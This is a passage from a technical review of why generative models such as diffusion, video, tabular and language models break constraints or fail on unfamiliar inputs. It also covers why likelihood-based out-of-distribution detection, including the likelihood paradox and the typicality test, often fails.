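Training does little to correct errors in the gap between clean values. At σ = 0.1, it takes noise of ten standard deviations to move a clean value to the midpoint, so practically no training example lands there. The training loss averages squared errors over noisy training examples, so it can be tiny even when the error in the gap is huge. Li and colleagues list this mismatch between largest and average error among the limitations of their theorem. They also don't track how errors build up from step to step.

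A stranded sample is an unfamiliar intermediate state for the network, even if the user's request is familiar. This does not count as distribution shift, and checking whether the request is novel would not reveal the unfamiliar state.

### Later evidence on smoothing

*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same diagnosis and proposes correcting the score between modes. Bhosale and colleagues found that, on three one-dimensional Gaussians, penalising large network weights more heavily made the learned score smoother and put more samples between the modes. Reducing the number of training examples had the same effect.

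They then added a training penalty for scores that change too slowly from place to place. The table shows violation rates in percent for models that take no input. The latent diffusion model generates a compressed representation, which a decoder turns into an image.

| Images | Standard diffusion | With sharper score | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 29.5 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Playing cards | 22.4 | 2.3 | 17.6 |
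| Chessboards | 71.0 | 56.0 | 11.7 |

Sharpening the score removed about 90% of the violations for shapes and cards, which supports the smoothing explanation. It removed about 20% for chessboards, where switching to latent diffusion helped far more. For chess, the representation in which a model generates therefore seems to matter at least as much as the penalty.

The 29.5% rate for simple shapes is about six times what Aithal and colleagues reported, partly because Bhosale and colleagues also count missing and misplaced shapes. In their results for hands, the standard model's violation rate is 11% in one comparison and 23% in another.

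Developers can't remove all smoothing, because smoothing also lets a model generate new outputs. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows that when training points are spread evenly along a line, a smoothed score fills the gaps between them with new points on the line. Without smoothing, the sampler would return the training points themselves.

Interpolation produces valid outputs when the points between the examples also satisfy the constraint. If two examples on the unit circle are 10 degrees apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.004 inside the circle, which a tolerance of 0.01 would accept. If they are 90 degrees apart, the midpoint is 0.29 inside, which the same tolerance would reject.

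### Too few sampling steps

A sampler can break a constraint even with a perfect score. At each noise level, the exact score points towards the average of all clean outputs that could have produced the current noisy one. If the clean outputs lie on a unit circle, this average falls inside the circle. For a noisy point at radius 1, it is 0.005 inside when σ = 0.1 and 0.14 inside when σ = 0.5. A sampler that jumped from that point at σ = 0.5 to a finished output in one step would miss the circle by 0.14. With more steps, the sampler can settle on one part of the circle before the noise is gone.

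Samplers also often stop slightly before the noise reaches zero, partly because the score diverges as the noise vanishes when the data lie on a manifold. The finished sample keeps a little noise in the directions normal to the manifold. Mimikos-Stamatopoulos and colleagues include early stopping in their bounds. They list the error from taking a finite number of steps as a separate source but do not analyse it.

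### Rules that link distant parts

Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, trained unconditional diffusion models on four kinds of simple drawings, each with a coarse rule and a fine one. In the first kind, the coarse rule was that a sun and a pole's shadow were on opposite sides of the pole, and the fine rule was that a straight line joined the sun's centre, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow. In another, the coarse rule was that two touching circles had different radii, and the fine rule was that the ratio of the radii was exactly √2.

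Only one generated image across all four tasks broke a coarse rule. The images followed the fine rules much less closely, with measured lengths that clearly departed from the required proportions. The same measurements on the training images recovered the rules almost perfectly, so measurement error does not explain the departures. The conclusion was the same with larger training sets, higher resolution and newer network architectures.

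The success on coarse rules is less impressive than it sounds because Han and colleagues tested only the images that contained every required element. Between 25% and 42% of the generated images lacked one, such as the shadow, and were classed as invalid. If we count a missing element as a constraint violation, the violation rate is at least 25% in every task.

An image that breaks a coarse rule is far from anything in the training set, but a shadow a pixel or two too long is enough to break a fine one. The training loss adds up errors pixel by pixel, so it hardly penalises such a shadow, and it has no term that compares the shadow with the sun. Han and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained on simplified data, in which the sizes of two parts must match, keeps at least a constant error in the score and so never learns the rule precisely. The proof does not cover the large networks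 in current use, but Han and colleagues also found mismatched shadows and reflections in images from two of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev.

### Equality constraints

The fine rules are equations, and the outputs that satisfy them exactly, like the points on the circle, have probability zero under a density spread over the full output space. Bhosale and colleagues note that standard diffusion samplers have such a density because each step draws from a Gaussian with positive variance. A better score can bring samples closer to satisfying the equation, but not exactly.

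Language models produce discrete symbols, so they can satisfy an equation exactly, but they don't always do so. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a language model had to predict how annotators would spread their ratings over a scale from −5 to 5, using eleven weights that sum to 1. The output was correct JSON, but only 86.2% of the predictions complied with the required format, mostly because the weights often did not sum exactly to 1. The last weight must equal one minus the sum of the ten before it, so this equation also links distant parts of the output.

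### Errors that accumulate token by token

An autoregressive model usually gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, including tokens that would make the text invalid. A long output can therefore break a rule even when the chance of a violation at each step is small. For example, if each token independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, a 500-token text is valid with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, so about 39% of such texts contain a violation. In practice, the risk is concentrated at certain tokens, such as closing brackets, and later tokens can repair some mistakes.

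After producing a wrong token, the model also conditions on it when picking the next one. If the training texts rarely contained such a mistake, the model continues from an unfamiliar beginning, even though the original request may have been familiar. The diffusion sample stranded between two modes is a similar case.

Models can produce invalid text even without random sampling. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 language models on extracting information into JSON, with the schema in the prompt. In its main setting, the models always took the most probable next token, which removes random draws. All 21 models passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time. The benchmark also tested three models with schema enforcement. Without it, their pass rates on the 115 tasks based on audio were only 77% to 87%.

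The fraction of correct values was even lower, with no model above 80.4% overall, which means that many outputs were valid but wrong. We can't be certain that these failures occurred on familiar inputs, because the developers of the leading models do not publish their training data. But JSON is common enough on the web that the format itself should be familiar.

### Violation rates in tables

Generators of synthetic tables allow a cleaner test because they usually take no input beyond the table they were trained on, and many rules are easy to check, such as that a total equals the sum of its parts. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) distinguishes the violation rate, which is the share of rows that break at least one constraint, from the sample-wise coverage, which is the average share of constraints that a row breaks. The two can differ widely. If a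 table has 29 constraints and each row has an independent 1% chance of breaking each one, the coverage is 1% but the violation rate is about 25%.

*Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) tested four generators on seven public datasets: a statistical model, an adversarially trained network, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model. Language-model agents searched each dataset for constraints and found up to 12 equations and 29 linear inequalities. Each generator failed in a different pattern, depending on the type of constraint. Score smoothing can't be the common cause, since only one of the four is a diffusion model. Some of the discovered constraints may be regularities of the data rather than structural constraints.

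*Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) used rules given in advance and likewise found that five generators, none of them a diffusion model, violated them. For a dataset of house sales, for instance, their samples included combinations of postcode and price that the rules exclude.

*TabSCM* (2026) checked whether the coordinates of generated homes lay in California. As with the crystals in MP-20, some of the real training data (2.24%) also failed, probably because the state boundary came from a separate source. The other three checks compared columns within a row, such as whether a level of education matched its numerical code. GReaT, which uses a language model to write each row as text, had the lowest violation rates overall. A language model can learn to repeat a level of education and its code together as exact strings, whereas a diffusion model has to generate the code as a continuous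 value.

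## What generative models do with unfamiliar inputs

A model trained on angles from 0 to 180 degrees will return some point when a user asks for 270, but the training data don't determine which one. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026), a paper on video prediction, notes that a network's behaviour beyond its training distribution depends on the tendencies built into its architecture.

### Five responses

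The table shows five ways the circle model could respond to a request for 270 degrees, where the correct output is (0, −1).

| Response | How it could arise | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest training case | The model returns its answer for 180° | (−1, 0) | Valid but wrong |
| Ignoring part of the input | The model gets the horizontal position right but ignores which half of the circle the angle is in | (0, 1) | Valid but wrong |
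| Recombining familiar parts | The model applies a learned quarter turn to its answer for 180° | (0, −1) | Correct |
| Extrapolating | The model has learned (cos c, sin c) and evaluates it at 270° | (0, −1) | Correct |
| Breaking the constraint | The model continues in a straight line from 180° | (−1, −1.57) | Violating |

The straight line in the last row is the tangent at 180 degrees, where the correct point moves down by one unit per radian. Following the line for another 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, leads to a point 1.86 units from the centre. Of the five outputs, only this one would fail a constraint check.

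A model may be able to recombine operations it has learned but unable to extrapolate to a new one, even when both should give the same output. In *BRo-JEPA* (2026), a model learned to add 1 or 2 to a digit and to subtract 1 or 2 from it. Applying +1 three times approximated +3, but requesting +3 directly failed.

Copying the nearest training case and ignoring features of the input are overlapping behaviours, because which case is nearest depends on which features count towards the distance. Experiments with video models have measured which features count.

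### Learning physical laws from video

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained video diffusion models from scratch, so they knew exactly which inputs were familiar to the models. They used a two-dimensional physics simulator to make videos of three events: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding elastically, and a ball falling with some initial horizontal speed. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the other 29.

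The training videos had balls with radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units. The out-of-distribution tests used smaller or larger balls, speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6, or both. To score a video, Kang and colleagues recovered each ball's velocity from the pixels and averaged its absolute difference from the correct velocity. This procedure gives an error of 0.010 on the simulator's own videos of constant motion, so we should not expect any model to do better.

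For constant motion, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012 on new videos from the familiar range and 0.427 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. More data did not reliably help. The OOD error of a model with 89.5 million parameters fell from 0.433 with 30,000 training videos to 0.328 with 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters was no better.

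We can't tell from these averages how completely the models copied familiar speeds. A model that always used the nearest training speed would be off by 0.5 when the correct speed was 4.5 and by 2 when it was 6. The averages also include tests in which only the ball's size was unfamiliar.

Two possible remedies failed. Kang and colleagues took Stable Video Diffusion, which had been pretrained on internet videos, and fine-tuned it on the same task. Its OOD error was 0.908. In the collision task, giving the model the initial state as numbers raised the OOD error slightly, and describing that state in words raised the error much more.

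Kang and colleagues also tested speeds missing from the middle of the training range. When the models were trained on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, balls that started at a speed in between sped up or slowed down towards one of the two training ranges. With a narrower gap, the models got most of the missing speeds right. The wide-gap result suggests that high speed isn't the main cause of the models' errors, though fast balls might be harder for any model, since a ball at speed 6 crosses the ten-unit scene in under two seconds. For collisions, the researchers removed square regions from the grid of possible speeds for the two balls. Errors were small when training data surrounded the missing region and large outside the convex hull of the training data (the smallest convex region containing all of it).

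### New combinations of familiar objects

The combinatorial tests used a different simulator, PHYRE, in which objects fall and hit each other. Every video contained a red ball and four of eight other object types, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which gives 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues held out ten combinations and asked ten human raters whether the generated videos obeyed physical laws. The table shows the share of videos the raters judged abnormal.

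| Model parameters | Combinations in training | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the smallest training set included every pair of object types, but the model still failed on most new combinations. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the amount of data. The experiment doesn't separate the two, because each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the larger training sets had more of both.

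The abnormal videos mostly showed constraint violations, in which objects vanished or changed shape, such as a rigid bar that snapped and then became whole again. The raters judged only whether a video looked plausible, so they would have passed one in which the ball bounced convincingly in the wrong direction. The 10% is therefore closer to the rate of constraint violations than to the rate of all failures.

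Some recombinations worked well in simpler scenes. When half of the training videos showed a blue square moving beside a stationary red ball, and the other half showed the ball bouncing off a wall beside a stationary square, the model could generate both moving at once. But when no training video showed the red ball bouncing, the ball sometimes disappeared after a collision.

### Which features decide the nearest case

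Kang and colleagues paired two features in training and swapped the pairings in testing to find out which features the models used to match new inputs to training examples. One model was trained only on red balls and blue squares. When its input showed a blue ball, the ball turned into a blue square right after the input frames, and a red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour took priority over shape. A model trained on small red balls and large blue balls changed the ball's size and kept its colour in all 202 test cases. Across all pairs, the order of priority was colour, size, velocity, then shape.

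The order is less strict than it appears from those counts. When the training data covered ranges of sizes and speeds instead of two extreme values, the model usually preserved both, even in new combinations. Colour still overrode velocity. A model trained on slow red balls and fast blue ones made slow blue balls speed up. A control model trained only on red balls preserved size and speed accurately, so the conflict with colour caused the change.

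Kang and colleagues suggest that the model keeps whichever feature would take the most pixel changes to alter. Recolouring a ball changes every pixel in it, while turning it into a square changes only the corners. They tested this with red rings and blue balls, where changing the shape means filling in the hole. The model then sometimes changed a test ring's colour and sometimes its shape, instead of always keeping its colour. The order in which the model prioritises features may therefore reflect how these videos look more than any general ranking.

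Nearness in velocity doesn't explain all the copying either. In another test, the training speeds were 2.5 to 4, and the training set included mirrored videos with balls moving left. The model then sometimes made a slow ball moving right reverse direction. For a ball moving right at a speed of 1, the nearest rightward training velocity differs by 1.5 and the nearest leftward one by 3.5. If the model was copying a nearby training case, as Kang and colleagues propose, nearness must depend on something other than the difference in velocity.

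### Why a video can look lawful and follow the wrong law

The rule "keep the ball's speed, but raise it to 1 if it is lower and cut it to 4 if it is higher" fits the training videos as well as the law of inertia does. The two rules differ only outside the training range of 1 to 4, like (cos c, sin c) and (cos c, |sin c|) on the circle. Under the wrong rule, a ball that enters at speed 5 continues at a constant speed of 4. The generated frames on their own obey the law of inertia, and the speed changes only between the last input frame and the first generated one. The video is therefore valid but wrong if the constraint covers only the generated frames, and it violates the constraint if the input frames are covered too.

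The error could be harder to detect with a falling ball, because any parabola is a possible path under some strength of gravity. A model could get gravity wrong by half and still pass a check on the shape of the path. Perturbation tests, covered in their own section, can expose this kind of error by making a small edit to a scene that changes the correct outcome.

*PhysWeep* (2026) calls the idea that models fall back on familiar values "case clamping" and tests it on open video models. One of these, LTX-Video, produced only one usable clip in 110 attempts to generate a pendulum swinging at an unfamiliar frequency. Researchers can measure which law a model follows only if it produces a recognisable pendulum.

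### Regular, unconventional and impossible tools

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *TAILOR*, tested large commercial and open models on 80 everyday tasks, each with five tools. The regular tool is the usual one, such as a hammer for driving a nail. Two unconventional tools, such as a heavy book, have the properties the task needs but are rarely used for it. Two impossible tools lack a necessary property, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot. A correct output still exists for an impossible tool, because the model can show the attempt failing.

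The table gives human ratings of interaction accuracy, the share of checklist questions about the action and its result that an output satisfied. The prompts did not reveal the outcome. The first model generates images and the others generate videos.

| Model | Regular | Unconventional | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana-2 | 78% | 55% | 51% |
| Sora-2 | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Veo-3.1 | 80% | 47% | 42% |
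| Wan-2.2 | 51% | 28% | 30% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 47% | 34% | 20% |

For all models except HunyuanVideo, most of the drop comes between regular and unconventional tools. The most common problem in the videos also changed with the type of tool. With regular tools, it was implausible motion, such as a hammer that touches the nail without a swing. With unconventional tools, it was a tool behaving as if it had the wrong properties, such as a book that acts like a soft object. With impossible tools, it was abrupt change between frames, such as a walnut that is suddenly cracked although nothing pressed on it.

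Image models failed differently on impossible tools, where they most often ignored the instruction and showed, for example, a sponge slicing a carrot as a knife would. In the terms of the circle model, they ignored the part of the input that made the request unusual. With regular and unconventional tools, the most common failure was that the intended result did not occur, such as when a nail stayed where it was. With regular tools, objects of the wrong size, shape or material were equally common.

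Li, Hong and colleagues also tried prompts that described the correct outcome. With these prompts, Nano-Banana-2's rating for unconventional tools rose from 55% to 60%, but Sora-2's fell from 49% to 46% and Veo's from 47% to 45%. Failure to predict what should happen is therefore not the video models' only problem.

The benchmark can't show how much of the drop is due to unfamiliarity. It reasonably assumes that the unusual tools are rare in the training data, but it doesn't control for difficulty. Raters also gave the scenes with unusual tools lower marks for visual quality (3.2 out of 5 for Sora-2, compared with 3.9 for scenes with regular tools), so the drop is not confined to physics.

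Violations are also common in ordinary scenes. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 fast, the first frame and a caption of real videos of everyday physical events. People could see at least one physical error in 83.3% of the generated third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones.

### Whether newer models change the 2025 picture

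Some 2026 results are more favourable than those of Kang and colleagues. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six pretrained video models to predict how an object hanging from a ceiling swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. They used only the standard flow-matching loss, with no physics term. The best model, Wan, predicted the motion accurately for new patterns of shaking, new objects and new scenes. In a test where the object started at an angle of 60 degrees, five of the six models followed the correct motion when given two seconds of earlier video. Only Wan did so from a single frame, with three of four random seeds.

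The results don't necessarily conflict. A new pattern of shaking can still be close to the training patterns, whereas Kang and colleagues chose speeds outside the training range. But *Learning How the World Evolves* claims that its model is the first video world model to extrapolate outside the training range. That model was designed to learn the dynamics, and the paper leaves richer scenes to future work.

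How well a model handles unfamiliar inputs also depends on the physics involved. In *ACWM-Phys* (2026), a model that predicts the effects of actions could still track cubes pushed to unfamiliar positions, but it got noticeably worse on cloth, particles and robots with many joints. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that current models do worse when several laws apply in sequence, because the state produced by one event has to carry over correctly into the next.

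A model may also contain physical information that doesn't reach its output. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal states of video diffusion models can be used to tell whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the models' own videos violate the same physical laws. A video that violates a physical law is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned nothing about that law.

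The 2025 finding that more data from the same range and a larger network don't produce extrapolation still holds for standard training from scratch. The newer results count against the broader claim that video models can only copy. *TAILOR* still finds a wide gap for the large general models, though it tested the 2025 versions of Sora and Veo. Copying also occurs outside video, and the section on protein–ligand structure prediction discusses ligand poses copied from training data.

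### Geometric decoupling

Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, look for signs of unfamiliar requests inside latent diffusion models. They treat the model as a map from a latent code z to an image, nudge z in several random directions, and record how the image changes. The changes form a matrix J, the Jacobian restricted to those directions, from which they compute two quantities.

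Local scaling measures how much the map stretches a small region around z. It is the sum of the logarithms of J's singular values, which are the stretching factors along perpendicular directions. In two dimensions, a map that stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and the other by 2 has a local scaling of log 3 + log 2 = log 6 ≈ 1.79.

Local complexity measures how quickly the map bends. At each z, moving in one direction changes the image most. Local complexity is how much this direction turns, on average, between z and a nearby point, divided by the distance between them. If the direction turns by 0.1 radians over a distance of 0.01, local complexity is about 10.

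Liang and colleagues compared local complexity and local scaling with the amount of fine detail, such as edges and texture, in the image change along that strongest direction. They paired normal prompts with unusual ones, such as "a penguin swimming with flippers" with a penguin flying high in the sky. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rank correlation between local complexity and detail was 0.41 for normal prompts and 0.08 for unusual ones, while the correlation between local scaling and detail barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.82. In a second model, FLUX.1, the correlation for complexity fell less, from 0.45 to 0.27. They call this loss of correlation between complexity and detail geometric decoupling. The map tends to bend where there is detail to encode when the prompt is normal, but its bending has little to do with detail when the prompt is unusual.

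Unusual prompts also made the map from starting noise to output less smooth. Liang and colleagues moved gradually between two starting noises and generated an image at each step. The path through the final latent codes was 18% longer for unusual prompts, although its end points were only about 4% further apart. A small change in the noise therefore tended to change the result more.

The paper also describes a surge in both local complexity and local scaling on unusual prompts, but its detection results contradict this. As detectors of unusual prompts, local complexity had an AUROC of 0.427 and local scaling 0.199, so both tended to be lower on those prompts. Reversing the score for local scaling would give an AUROC of 0.801, almost as good as the 0.816 that Liang and colleagues report for their proposed detector, complexity divided by detail. That detector is hard to reconcile with their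 finding that median detail rose by 59% on unusual prompts. If complexity stayed about the same, the ratio should have fallen.

It is also unclear whether decoupling indicates failure. A good picture of a flying penguin is a correct response to a request for one, even though no such photograph exists. Liang and colleagues focus on cases where the output was anomalous, and they acknowledge that their diagnosis applies only when a hallucination has occurred. Selecting cases by output makes it hard to separate the effect of an unfamiliar request from the effect of a strange image.

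### When extrapolation is provably correct

A model can extrapolate reliably if the true relation between input and output has a known structure and the model shares it. The simplest such structure is a sum. Suppose an output depends on two factors, and each contributes its own part: f(u, v) = g(u) + h(v). Three observed combinations then determine the fourth:

f(u′, v′) = f(u′, v) + f(u, v′) − f(u, v).

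*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes a general theorem. If a decoder adds up separate parts and matches the true generator on the training data, it also matches it on every combination of the factor values seen in training. The assumption that the image is a sum of separate parts holds for two objects drawn in different areas, but fails if one object can cover the other.

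von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, allow the outputs to combine in more complicated ways. Their motivating case is biology, where researchers switch off single genes and want to predict the effect of switching off two at once. They assume that each measurement comes from

x = f(z + Wa),

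where z is the hidden state of an untreated cell, a lists which genes are off, and each column of W is the shift that one gene causes. The decoder f can be highly nonlinear, but the shifts must simply add.

The theorem compares two models that match the data equally well for every treatment in training. If f is smooth and invertible, z is Gaussian with a known number of dimensions, and the observed shifts cover every direction of the latent space, then the two models' latent spaces can differ only by a rotation or reflection O. A treatment that causes a shift s in the first model causes Os in the second. A new double treatment shifts the first model's state by s₁ + s₂ and the second's by Os₁ + Os₂ = O(s₁ + s₂), which is the same shift in rotated or reflected coordinates. Both models therefore predict the same distribution for the double treatment, so the training data determine that prediction.

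The result covers any new treatment that is a linear combination of the treatments in training, with each measured relative to a reference such as untreated cells. It doesn't cover switching off a gene that was never switched off in training. A researcher could recover the whole latent space by switching off two genes and still not know where switching off a third would shift it.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data that satisfied the additive assumption. The two latent variables were an angle and the logarithm of a radius, so the outputs were points in the plane, much as in the circle model. (Angles repeat after a full turn, so this decoder isn't strictly invertible, but the simulated angles were too small for that to matter.) The test included two new combinations of treatments. The first led to a latent region that a training treatment had already covered,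 and the prediction was accurate. The second led to a radius of about 7.4, while the training treatments were centred on radii of 1 and 2.7. The method found the right place in latent space, but the decoder had been trained on almost no data from there, and its output did not fully match the true distribution.

The theorem avoids this problem because a Gaussian has nonzero density everywhere, so with unlimited data every treatment would occasionally produce every possible output. The guarantee therefore covers new treatments but not new kinds of output. It would not help the circle model at 270 degrees, because no amount of training data on the upper half would show what the lower half looks like.

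Noise can sometimes supply the missing examples. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) builds on methods that assume noise is added before the nonlinear function is applied, as in f(c + noise). If the circle's training angles varied in this way, a request for 180 degrees would sometimes produce the correct point for 190, so the training data would extend slightly past the requested range.

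On real gene data, the additive assumption is only a hypothesis. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained on cells with single-gene changes and a quarter of the double changes, then tested on held-out doubles. Their method beat earlier deep-learning methods but only matched a linear version that adds the shifts directly to the measurements. They suggest that noise in the data may hide any benefit from the nonlinear decoder. The result is compatible with additive shifts but is not evidence that finding them requires a learned latent space.

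Standard diffusion models don't build in any of these assumptions. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) finds that ordinary conditional diffusion models have difficulty combining conditions at generation time when the target lies outside the distributions they were trained on. Representing operations as vectors that add may not be enough either. The model in *BRo-JEPA* did this, but the direct request for +3 still failed because nothing forced the rest of the network to preserve the addition.

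## Whether a generative model can detect unfamiliar inputs

A model that estimates densities seems able to warn developers when the training data don't determine the correct output for an input. Training raises the density of the examples, and the total probability has to stay at one, so inputs unlike the examples should have a low density. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to a network's training inputs and refusing to make a prediction for any input whose density is too low.

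### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that using likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs fails on common image datasets. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood of test images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072), so a lower figure means a more likely image. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. The model therefore assigned the house numbers a higher log-likelihood, by an average of about 3,300 bits per image, or 2,290 nats (the equivalent unit for natural logarithms).

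Other models and datasets gave similar results. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, and Glow trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the results. However, Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

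A flow's log likelihood is the sum of two terms, the log density of the latent vector z and a volume term (the log determinant). The log density was slightly lower for house numbers, as one would hope, but the volume term was higher and outweighed it. When Nalisnick and colleagues restricted Glow so that the volume term was the same for every image, the house numbers still scored higher.

To explain this, they expanded the log density to second order around a point x₀. If the training data and the other data q both have mean x₀, the linear term vanishes, which leaves

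E_q[log p(x)] − E_train[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_train)],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀ and each Σ is a covariance matrix. If the log density curves downward at x₀ and q varies less than the training data, the right-hand side is positive. For the restricted Glow, it becomes

(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²)/(2σ²),

with one term per colour channel. The α's depend on the learned weights, and σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian. The number 12.3 is the gap between the summed pixel variances of the two datasets in the first channel, 61.9 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6 for SVHN. Squares can't be negative, so no choice of weights could reverse the sign. The formula also implies that reducing an image's contrast should raise its likelihood, and it did for both datasets.

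Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion crude. The means are only roughly equal, and the result about the sign doesn't cover the ordinary Glow.

### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

Even a model with no errors can assign a higher density to an atypical input than to its typical samples. For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, the log density is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. A typical sample has ‖x‖² ≈ 3,072, so the log density at the origin is about 1,536 nats higher than there. However, the chance that a sample lands within half the typical distance of the origin is below 10⁻⁴²⁰, because that region has so little volume.

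Under this model, data from a narrower Gaussian with variance 0.8 have an average log density 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 307 nats higher than the model's own samples, whose log density has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. The second-order formula for the difference in means is exact in this case.

### What the competing explanations predict

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) use the Gaussian to explain the paradox. They argue that familiar data lie in the typical set, the region where −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy. If so, a detector can catch house numbers because their likelihood is too high. The explanation also fits the observation that the CIFAR-10 model never generated images that looked like house numbers.

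Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem put the emphasis on the entropy of the data being scored. For data from q, the average log likelihood is

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H(q) is the entropy of q. A dataset can differ greatly from the training data and still score well if it is simple enough. This accounts for the direction of the effect, since house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles. It also suggests a remedy, which is to divide p(x) by the density r(x) of a reference model. The entropy then cancels, leaving −KL(q‖p) + KL(q‖r).

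*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) compiles benchmark results that make this remedy look less convincing. One method uses the size of the compressed image file as its reference. On a diffusion model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.921 when CIFAR-10 counted as familiar, but detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.080 when SVHN counted as familiar. Uncorrected likelihood scored 0.091 and 0.990 on the same two tasks. The correction therefore mostly reversed the bias towards simple images instead of removing it, perhaps because the term KL(q‖r) also varies with the data.

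The Gaussian prior that flows assign to z does not seem to be the cause, at least in the restricted Glow. According to the second-order formula, replacing it with a Laplace or logistic distribution would not help, because the logarithms of those densities also curve downward.

The last explanation is estimation error. If the SVHN house numbers lay entirely outside the support of the training distribution, a perfect model would give them a density of zero, and their average log likelihood would be minus infinity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit is probably part of the problem, since the values are finite in practice. If so, better models should detect unfamiliar inputs more reliably. Diffusion models generate far more realistic images than the flows of 2018, but detecting SVHN by its low likelihood under a diffusion model trained on CelebA still gave an AUROC of 0.105. Better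 image quality has therefore not been enough, although the diffusion model's density is also imperfect.

These explanations are compatible. The Gaussian example shows that the paradox can occur without estimation error, while the support argument suggests that error contributes to it on real images. Models confined to a lower-dimensional surface may behave differently, because the entropy formula doesn't directly apply to them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem mention flows of this kind that were trained on images of clothing and correctly gave handwritten digits lower likelihoods.

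### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the idea of a typical set into a test on batches of M images:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training set to estimate the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M images from held-out familiar data, and record how far each batch's average −log p(x) is from that estimate.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Compute the same distance for a new batch, and reject the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

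With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while wrongly rejecting about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs in 100 categories, rejecting only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on CelebA, the CIFAR images were closer to the entropy estimate than CelebA's own test images, so no threshold could have separated them.

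Detection also depended on the model. After training on images of clothing, an autoregressive model almost never rejected batches of 25 images of letters, but a variational autoencoder rejected every batch.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula explains how such failures can occur. The test compares the average likelihood of new data with the entropy of the familiar data, and a large divergence can offset the new data's low entropy. In the Gaussian example, suppose new data have variance 1.2 in half of the dimensions and 0.8 in the other half. Their average ‖x‖² is still 3,072, so the test would accept them. The test also needs batches, which limits its practical use because users often submit one request at a time.

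### Density depends on the representation

As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarise it, Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argued in 2020 that detection by likelihood is unreliable even with a perfect density model, because the result changes when we represent the same data differently.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so a detector that flags low densities would flag 0.1 first. If we instead record w = 1 − √(1 − x²), from which x can be recovered, the density of w is 2(1 − w). The same two points become w ≈ 0.56 and w ≈ 0.005, with densities of 0.87 and 1.99, so the detector would flag x = 0.9 first. If we record u = x², the density is 1 everywhere, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test could single out any point.

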